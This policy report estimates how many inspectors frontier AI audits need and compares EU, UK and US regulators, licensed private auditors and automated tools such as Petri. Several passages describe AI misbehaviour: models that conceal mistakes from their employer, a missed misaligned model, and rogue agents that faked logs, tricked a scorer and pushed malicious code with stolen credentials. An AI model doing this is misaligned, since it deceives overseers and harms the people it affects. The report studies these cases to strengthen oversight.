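Lawyers should be easier to find, at least in Brussels, because the Commission has enforced competition law for decades. Christoph points out that the team that enforces the Digital Services Act could draw on this experience and on a larger staff. Governments also already employ many biologists and cybersecurity specialists, but mostly in defence, health and intelligence agencies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the United States lacks workable arrangements for security clearances and data sharing that would let such experts help evaluate models.

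### Staff and budgets in late 2026

In mid-2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández quotes her in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* as saying that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

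The Office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. By the following summer it had grown by only about 15, so either it hired fewer people than planned or many of the recruits replaced people who had left.

Most of the 140 do other work, since the Office has well over 100 responsibilities. The staff most relevant to audits are in the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units together had 71 people in August 2026 and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts to open during 2027. The scientific panel's 60 independent experts have an advisory role, so they don't add to the number of inspectors.

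In August 2025, about 90 of UK AISI's 250 staff were technical. The institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards work. Computer Weekly reports that the government is also moving the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which may give its findings more influence on ministers.

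The same budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will investigate attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but it will presumably need some of the same engineers and security specialists as UK AISI.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. That is about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). IFP puts CAISI's funding at $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

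IFP's cost model gives a rough idea of how many people this money can support. It allows about $350,000 a year for each post, including pay and internal costs, then adds 10% for other overheads. Outside contracts and computing power add a further 18%:

cost per post = $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

At that rate, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. The actual number of staff could differ because IFP applies one salary to everyone from administrators to senior researchers.

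| Body | Staff | Funding | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, of whom 71 work in the safety and compliance units | €46.5 million initially | About 40 more posts in the two units in 2027 |
| UK AISI | Around 250, about 90 of them technical (August 2025) | Roughly $80 million a year, based on the Associated Press's comparison | An additional £120 million |
| CAISI | Enough money for about 22 to 33 posts | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027 |

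### Departures and halted reports at CAISI

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was out within days. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department said it had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still in the hiring process. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the department that Burns had been ousted four days into the job and that many blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials gave the same explanation.

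If they are right, Burns lost the job because of the experience that qualified him for it. Almost anyone who has worked on frontier models has worked for one of a few companies. A regulator has good reason to keep these people out of decisions about a former employer for a while, but if it refuses to hire them, it has few experienced candidates left.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over instead and resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Those three would be about a tenth of the staff in an organisation with 22 to 33 posts. NIST's careers page, updated at the end of September, says none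 of the six teams is hiring.

Reports differ on how much of CAISI's work has stopped. According to Hindustan Times, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to halt public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported halt later that month. The newspaper's sources said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with agencies, but Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, says that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring and could not talk to other agencies.

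CAISI did not stop publishing completely in June. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out in July. By November, however, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Several sources indicate that most public reports stopped, but the evidence for a general stop-work order is thin. Other regulators can't save time by using unpublished American results.

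### Estimates of the staff required

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's compliance and safety units needed at least 200 staff. Pour Demain, a think tank, has since recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, the think tank judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate for its upcoming enforcement work.

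If Pour Demain meant roughly the same two units as Voss, the AI Office is less than halfway to either 160 or 200 staff. The 40 posts planned for 2027 would bring the units to about 111 people. They would then need about 16 more people a year to reach 160 by the end of 2030, or about 30 more a year to reach 200. The whole Office grew by about 15 people between autumn 2025 and mid-2026, so 160 looks achievable.

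Voss made his estimate before the Office could investigate anyone and well before agents attacked Hugging Face. The EU has since given the Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. These changes suggest that 200 could be too low. But both figures cover far more work than audits, including oversight of the many smaller companies that must publish summaries of their training data.

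IFP explained its estimate for CAISI in more detail. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, estimated the people needed for each, and checked the results with evaluation organisations and against the staffing of bodies such as UK AISI. It estimated that a limited version of CAISI that ran only basic tests would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything in the plan would cost $84 million. At the same cost per post as before, those budgets would fund about 57 and 185 people.

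| Work in IFP's $84 million plan | Personnel cost | Approximate posts |
|---|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |

The rest of the money pays for managers, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing power. IFP expects that developing tests and standards will take nearly twice as many people as running the tests. It thinks many of these developers could later move to other work, because a test can be used for years before it needs a major update. That timescale seems optimistic for the hardest tests, given how quickly models solved UK AISI's Zero Energy range.

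Politicians still disagree widely about CAISI's budget. The bill H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told the July hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had earlier proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

The number of staff would matter even more if testing became compulsory. OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI be required to evaluate frontier models before release. Khan points out that under this plan CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. A shortage of testers would then let developers release models before the required evaluations were complete.

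### Inspectors at power plants, banks and aircraft makers

Other inspectorates provide a rough check on these estimates. American nuclear plants must have at least two resident inspectors each. At that ratio, the roughly five frontier AI developers that Khan counts would have about ten inspectors between them. The AI Office's safety unit already exceeds this ratio, with about eight people per developer, as did UK AISI in 2025, with about 18 technical staff per developer.

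The measure is misleading because resident inspectors are only part of a nuclear regulator's staff, which also includes specialists who review reactor designs and safety calculations. AI inspectors also have to invent many of their own tests, because they lack the nuclear industry's detailed rules. A reactor stays much the same for decades, while an AI developer may replace its main model several times a year.

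Banks are a closer comparison in some ways, since they constantly change their products and depend on complex software. American supervisors station permanent examiners only at the largest banks. An AI regulator might similarly send more people to a developer that runs thousands of agents internally than to one that mainly sells a chatbot. But AI inspectors have no measure of a developer's safety comparable to the capital ratio, which a bank examiner can recalculate from a bank's accounts.

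Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse a model's release. The FAA saves staff by authorising some of a manufacturer's own employees to do much of the work of certifying an aircraft, under the supervision of FAA officials. A count of FAA officials therefore understates how many people check a new design. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, congressional investigators criticised this arrangement because the company could put pressure on those employees. AI developers' safety teams can face the same pressure.

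Regulators of financial auditors need fewer people because they check other people's audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public board to inspect American accounting firms every year if they regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit 100 or fewer. The inspectors re-examine a selection of each firm's work. This approach depends on a large auditing profession with detailed standards, which frontier AI does not have yet.

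A ratio of inspectors to firms is most useful when a regulator supervises many similar firms and can spread its costs across them. A regulator that audits only five developers still has to build a full set of biology tests, secure its computers and employ lawyers. It would need most of the same staff to audit two.

### A worked estimate

A better approach is to add up the work. Suppose a regulator sends teams the size of Apollo's to five developers, three times a year each, for four months at a time:

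staff = developers × audits per year × team size × months per audit ÷ working months per person

staff = 5 × 3 × 6 × 4 ÷ 12 = 30

Each audit takes 24 person-months, so the 15 audits take 360 person-months a year. The three four-month audits at each developer fill the year, so this is the same as keeping a permanent team of six there.

The calculation assumes that everyone spends all 12 months on audits. If leave, training and time between audits left only nine months, the regulator would need 40 people. The table changes one assumption at a time. The shortest audit is the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. The calculation assumes 21 working days a month.

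| Assumption | Starting value | Range tried | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 3 to 10 | 18 to 60 |
| Audits of each developer per year | 3 | 1 to 6 | 10 to 60 |
| Team size | 6 | 3 to 12 | 15 to 60 |
| Length of an audit | 4 months | 6 working days to 4 months | 2 to 30 |
| Working months per person | 12 | 9 to 12 | 30 to 40 |

Doubling the number of developers, audits or team members doubles the staff required, so the assumption with the widest plausible range affects the estimate most. The length of an audit has the widest range, and the longest audits would require 14 times as many staff as the shortest. The number of audits has the next largest effect, changing the staff required by a factor of six. If each audit took 20 working days, as in the EU's code of practice, the regulator would need only about seven people.

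A regulator has to decide what it wants to find out before it can say how many inspectors it needs. Seven people might be enough to run existing tests on each new model, but they would not have time to follow a model through training or check how a company monitors its agents.

The number of developers matters more if the regulator also covers companies outside the frontier. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice, and a permanent team of six at each would take 162 people. Most of those companies don't make frontier models, so few would justify that much attention.

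The number of inspectors needed can also rise above the yearly average in busy periods. If three developers each gave notice of a new model in the same month, a regulator would need 18 people for three 20-day evaluations by teams of six, even though its yearly average is seven. Under a law with a deadline like the one OpenAI proposed, a regulator staffed for the average would miss some deadlines.

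The audit teams also need other people behind them. The next table is an illustration, with assumed numbers for everything except the audit teams.

| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Audit teams at five developers | 30 |
| Cover for leave, training and time between audits | 10 |
| Building and updating tests | 20 |
| Shared specialists in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, interpretability and statistics | 10 |
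| Security and computing | 5 |
| Lawyers and investigators | 10 |
| Managers and administrators | 10 |
| **Total** | **95** |

At IFP's cost per post, employing 95 people would take about $43 million a year, which is more than four times CAISI's regular budget and about half the cost of IFP's full plan.

Shortening the audits reduces this total by a much smaller share than it reduces the audit teams. With 20-day audits, the regulator would still need about 60 people, because it would still have to build tests, protect its systems and answer legal challenges. With ten developers and four-month audits, it would need about 140.

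The number of managers, policy staff and other non-technical employees is also very uncertain. The illustration follows IFP, which assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and says this is in line with UK AISI. But UK AISI's own figures for August 2025 imply almost two non-technical employees for every technical one. Some of the non-technical employees probably do policy work that IFP wouldn't count as support. With UK AISI's proportions, a regulator with the 75 technical staff in the table would have about 133 non-technical employees, for a total of just over 200, which is close to Voss's figure.

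Governments could reduce the total number of inspectors by sharing the work. If the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States each kept six people at the same five developers, they would need 90 inspectors in total, and every developer would have three teams asking for similar access. CAISI and UK AISI have already shared work on Kimi K3. Sharing would be harder inside companies, because the EU's AI Office has legal powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack, and American security agencies might not let CAISI pass on what it learned.

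The AI Office comes closest to having both the legal power and the staff for such a programme. If it fills all the posts planned for 2027, its safety and compliance units will have about 111 people. A programme with 95 staff would leave 16 of them to handle copyright, complaints and every other developer in the EU.

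## Private auditors and AI tools as substitutes for government inspectors

Few governments will have 95 people available to audit frontier models any time soon. A regulator with a smaller staff can license private firms to do the audits, or give part of the work to AI systems.

### How licensed auditing would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would oversee.

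The proposal for private regulators is meant to solve two problems. Officials are slow to turn a goal, such as preventing AI systems from helping with biological weapons, into technical requirements. Companies can do this faster, but then they also decide how much risk the public should accept. Under the proposal, the government would set the outcome and private regulators would work out how to achieve it.

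For biological weapons, the government would first announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license a company only if it convinced them that its testing justifies high confidence that an approved model won't make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means, re-examine the licensed companies often, and add more exact measures as the science improved.

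Developers could choose any licensed company and switch to another. Every licensed company would have to meet the government's standard, so they would compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public. The government could suspend or revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet the standard.

Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a similar system of "independent verification organisations". The main difference is that developers would choose whether to take part, so one that expected to fail could stay out. It would then give up the reward, which Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes as a trusted signal and greater legal clarity.

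Lawmakers have taken up versions of the idea in California's new verification law and the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped to draft. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.

There is little practical experience to draw on. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a one-day role-playing exercise with Transluce, in which participants worked through one case of AI that writes insecure code and another of AI that encourages self-harm. An exercise like this can expose gaps in the procedure, but it can't show whether a verifier would find a fault that a developer missed.

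### The case for private auditors

Private organisations can raise money and recruit faster than governments. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, up from contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. CAISI receives $10 million a year.

Hadfield and Clark expect a guaranteed market to attract investment in better auditing methods. Engineers could leave AI companies to found auditing firms and use their knowledge there. Investors could back several rival methods, and would bear the loss if one failed. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers have the incentives to invent better methods, but UK AISI built the Zero Energy range and helps to develop Petri, one of the best-known automated auditing tools.

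Private auditors could also work across borders. If one firm held licences from both the EU and the United Kingdom, a developer could admit one audit team instead of two. Each government could still set its own standard and refuse a licence to a firm whose methods it distrusted.

Private regulators would also do little to reduce the number of organizations a government must oversee at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might have to oversee only five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. But there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could end up overseeing as many auditors as developers. Hadfield and Clark also warn that competing regulators would struggle to survive in a market with only two or three developers.

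The existing evaluators are small for the job. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. CNBC gives no staff numbers for Apollo Research or Transluce, but Apollo has committed a team of six to OpenAI. If METR kept permanent teams of six at five developers, it would need at least 60% of its staff to fill them.

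Larger firms can grow faster. Accenture, Faculty's owner, could presumably move consultants into auditing. Training them to judge a frontier model would take longer.

### The credit-rating objection

Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares licensed AI auditors with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into investments and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. If an agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could switch to a more lenient one. Strict agencies lost customers immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

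An AI developer that chooses its auditor could shop around in the same way. If every licensed auditor formally meets the government's standard, the developer has a reason to pick the quickest and cheapest. An auditor that spent an extra month looking for a hidden fault would have higher costs and an unhappier client. Scholl adds that under Fathom's proposal, the only serious penalty a verifier could impose would be to drop the client, which would cut off its own income.

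Customers might not correct this. Some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. By contrast, someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because they would be inside if it burned.

Hadfield and Clark also use the rating agencies as a warning, but draw a different lesson: they say the law shielded the agencies from liability for mistakes and the government did not formally oversee their work. Scholl in effect argues that licensing isn't enough, because the government had certified the agencies. Both accounts can be true if officials certified the agencies but didn't check their ratings. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also accepts that developers' money could corrupt auditors. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff"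 to keep their clients.

The dispute therefore depends on whether a government could spot a lax auditor before a disaster. For self-driving cars, officials could compare the accident rates of the fleets that each auditor supervised. They can't do this for engineered epidemics, because if none occurs in five years, a careful auditor and a careless one will have the same record.

For rare catastrophes, the government would have to judge auditors by their methods instead of waiting for outcomes. It could test each applicant in an auditing game that includes some clean models. Setting a wider standard would be harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says researchers haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

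### Proposed repairs

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund. A developer could then no longer punish an unfavourable report by withholding the next fee. Anthropic also favours pooled or government money in the long term, but for now it pays Faculty directly.

Even with pooled funding, the developer could still withhold access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation but acknowledged a similar pressure afterward. Pooled funding would work much better alongside a legal right of access.

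If a public body assigned auditors to developers, perhaps at random, developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. He is right that auditors would no longer compete for clients. The public body could replace some of that competition by giving more work to auditors that found more planted faults, though this would reward them only for finding the kinds of fault that officials had thought to plant.

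Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to bargain for easier terms.

To check the auditors themselves, Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body like the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Hadfield and Clark also warn against underfunding oversight, blaming the failures over the Boeing 737 MAX partly on the Federal Aviation Administration's gross lack of funds for it.

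Even a well-funded body may hesitate to use its strongest penalty. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000, and that governments have avoided closing large accounting firms because so few remain. If only five firms could audit frontier models, withdrawing one firm's licence might leave a developer without an auditor for months. A regulator could prepare for this by keeping its own small audit team.

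AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance to developer-paid verifiers. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would lose its own money when claims arrived. This gives it a better incentive than an auditor has, but only up to the amount insured. If a policy covered $10 billion and an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the insurer would have no financial reason to worry about the other $90 billion.

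Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing merely for show, which is an argument for making audits compulsory. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they are only meeting a legal requirement, which makes it harder for an assessor to persuade them to make deeper changes. This is a problem for auditors who have no power to order changes, because they depend on persuasion.

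### How an automated auditor works

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball expects private auditors to use AI agents to do the work of much larger teams. Government inspectors could use the same tools.

Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. It uses an "auditor" model to test a target model and a "judge" model to score the results. To test whether the target would hide a costly mistake from its employer, for example, a researcher first describes the situation in a short "seed" instruction.

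The auditor model builds a scenario from the seed. It might write standing instructions that put the target model in charge of a company's payments, and invent a payment tool for the target to use. When the target uses the tool, the auditor makes up a result, such as the money going to the wrong account. The auditor then plays the manager and asks the target whether everything went well.

If the target admits the mistake, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try again with, say, a manager who has threatened to replace the target. Anthropic also lets the auditor write the beginning of the target's reply, to see how the target continues. After the conversation ends, the judge rates the transcript on several scales from 0 to 1. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts, checks the judge's ratings, and revises the seeds for another round.

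Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests look more realistic to the target model. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version of the tool developed with UK AISI's red team, now includes more than 170 seeds.

A regulator with few engineers can use this software without building its own, but it would need private seeds as well as the published ones. The auditor model invents the target model's surroundings, so a contradiction in the story may reveal the test to the target.

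### Success rates, false alarms and cost

The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first tests, on 14 leading models, found problems such as deception. Nobody knew how many problems the models had, so the tests couldn't measure what share Petri found.

In AuditBench, where researchers had planted the faults, the AI agent found them in only 58% of runs, even with the best tool. Anthropic's automated tests also missed the misalignment in "Hacker-Opus". A regulator therefore can't treat a clean automated audit as strong evidence of safety.

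AuditBench provides no false-alarm rate, but false alarms may be easier to manage than missed misbehaviour. Suppose a regulator ran 170 scenarios 50 times on each of five models, producing 42,500 transcripts. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of them, people would have to read 425 harmless transcripts. At 20 minutes each, that would take one person less than four weeks. But nobody would see the misbehaviour the judge missed unless the regulator also had people read a sample of the unflagged transcripts.

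Costs depend on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy range typically cost less than $200 each, and the range automatically shows whether an attack has succeeded. An investigation has no such check. The three investigators' six days at OpenAI would cost about $32,000, based on IFP's estimate of the cost of a government post. Their agents used free computing credits worth about $400,000, roughly 12 times as much.

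### The Hugging Face investigators' reliance on agents

The investigators had little choice but to use AI because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did most of the reading often managed other agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". METR says it had to delegate its analysis heavily to agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", a weakness it had also found in earlier work.

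The agents that searched the transcripts found 96 entries that the attacking agents had faked. The investigators then discovered several that the search had missed, including some by the agent that had set up the main message board. METR therefore thinks the true number is somewhat higher. The searching agents were also poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter the logs, so METR combined the two categories in its chart of the board's activity.

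Agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One of them made it sound harmless when an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it. Asking one copy of a model to check another is a weak safeguard if both make the same kind of mistake.

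METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Better instructions helped somewhat. But METR also says it could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI, so the practical alternative was to read far less. The agents were useful for finding passages worth reading, but much less reliable at explaining what those passages meant.

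The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against cyber misuse interfered with the analysis of the attack until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without those filters. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A regulator investigating a hostile company couldn't count on such help. It would need its own computing power and a model from someone else, perhaps an open-weight one.

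### Dividing the work

AI tools are best suited to tasks whose results a person or a program can check quickly. They can run known tests after every update, try thousands of variations on an attack, and search logs for suspicious passages. An auditor can repeat an attack to confirm that it breaks a safeguard, but confirming a tool's finding that 1,200 agents behaved innocently takes almost as much reading as the tool was meant to save.

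Private auditors can take on work that needs sustained judgement, including designing new tests, examining a model's internals and following its training. They can also question a developer's staff better than an AI tool can. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a new task of this kind, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI now writes at least 75% of their new code.

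In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The team as a whole must understand the design and how it behaves in practice, but doesn't have to explain aspects of deep learning that no one in the field understands. If the team fails, it must stop developing that work until it can explain it. Repeated failures would suspend the team's permission to release anything.

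The same test would be useful for auditors. An auditor who signs a report based on a thousand pages of AI-written analysis should be able to explain how the main findings follow from the original records. If they can't, the regulator has no accountable human judgement to rely on.

Other tasks need a public official because they involve legal force or a choice on the public's behalf. A private firm can report that a developer has refused access, but only the state can fine the developer for refusing. How much risk of an epidemic to accept in return for faster drug research is a political choice. An official with the power to question people may also learn things that an invited evaluator would not. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI fired in October, wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes his account.

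| Task | Private auditors | AI tools | Public officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tests of each version | Choose the tests and check samples | Run the tests and flag results | Repeat some of them |
| Attacks on safeguards | Plan the attacks and judge the harm | Try many variations | Set the level of risk that requires action |
| Large collections of logs | Interpret the findings and check the originals | Do the first search | Compel the developer to hand the logs over |
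| Staff interviews | Question willing staff | Compare answers with records | Question reluctant staff, where the law allows |
| Oversight of auditors | Report suspected cheating by competitors | Help to build test models | Assign, license and inspect auditors |
| Restrictions, recalls and fines | Recommend | None | Decide, and defend the decision in court |

A regulator that licensed private firms to carry out audits would still need most of its staff. In the illustrative programme of 95 people, private firms could replace the 40 who carry out audits or cover for those who do. If officials repeated one audit in five to check the auditors' work, using the same teams of six for four months, they would need about eight people. The total would then be 63, about a third fewer than before. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still have to recruit technical experts of its own.
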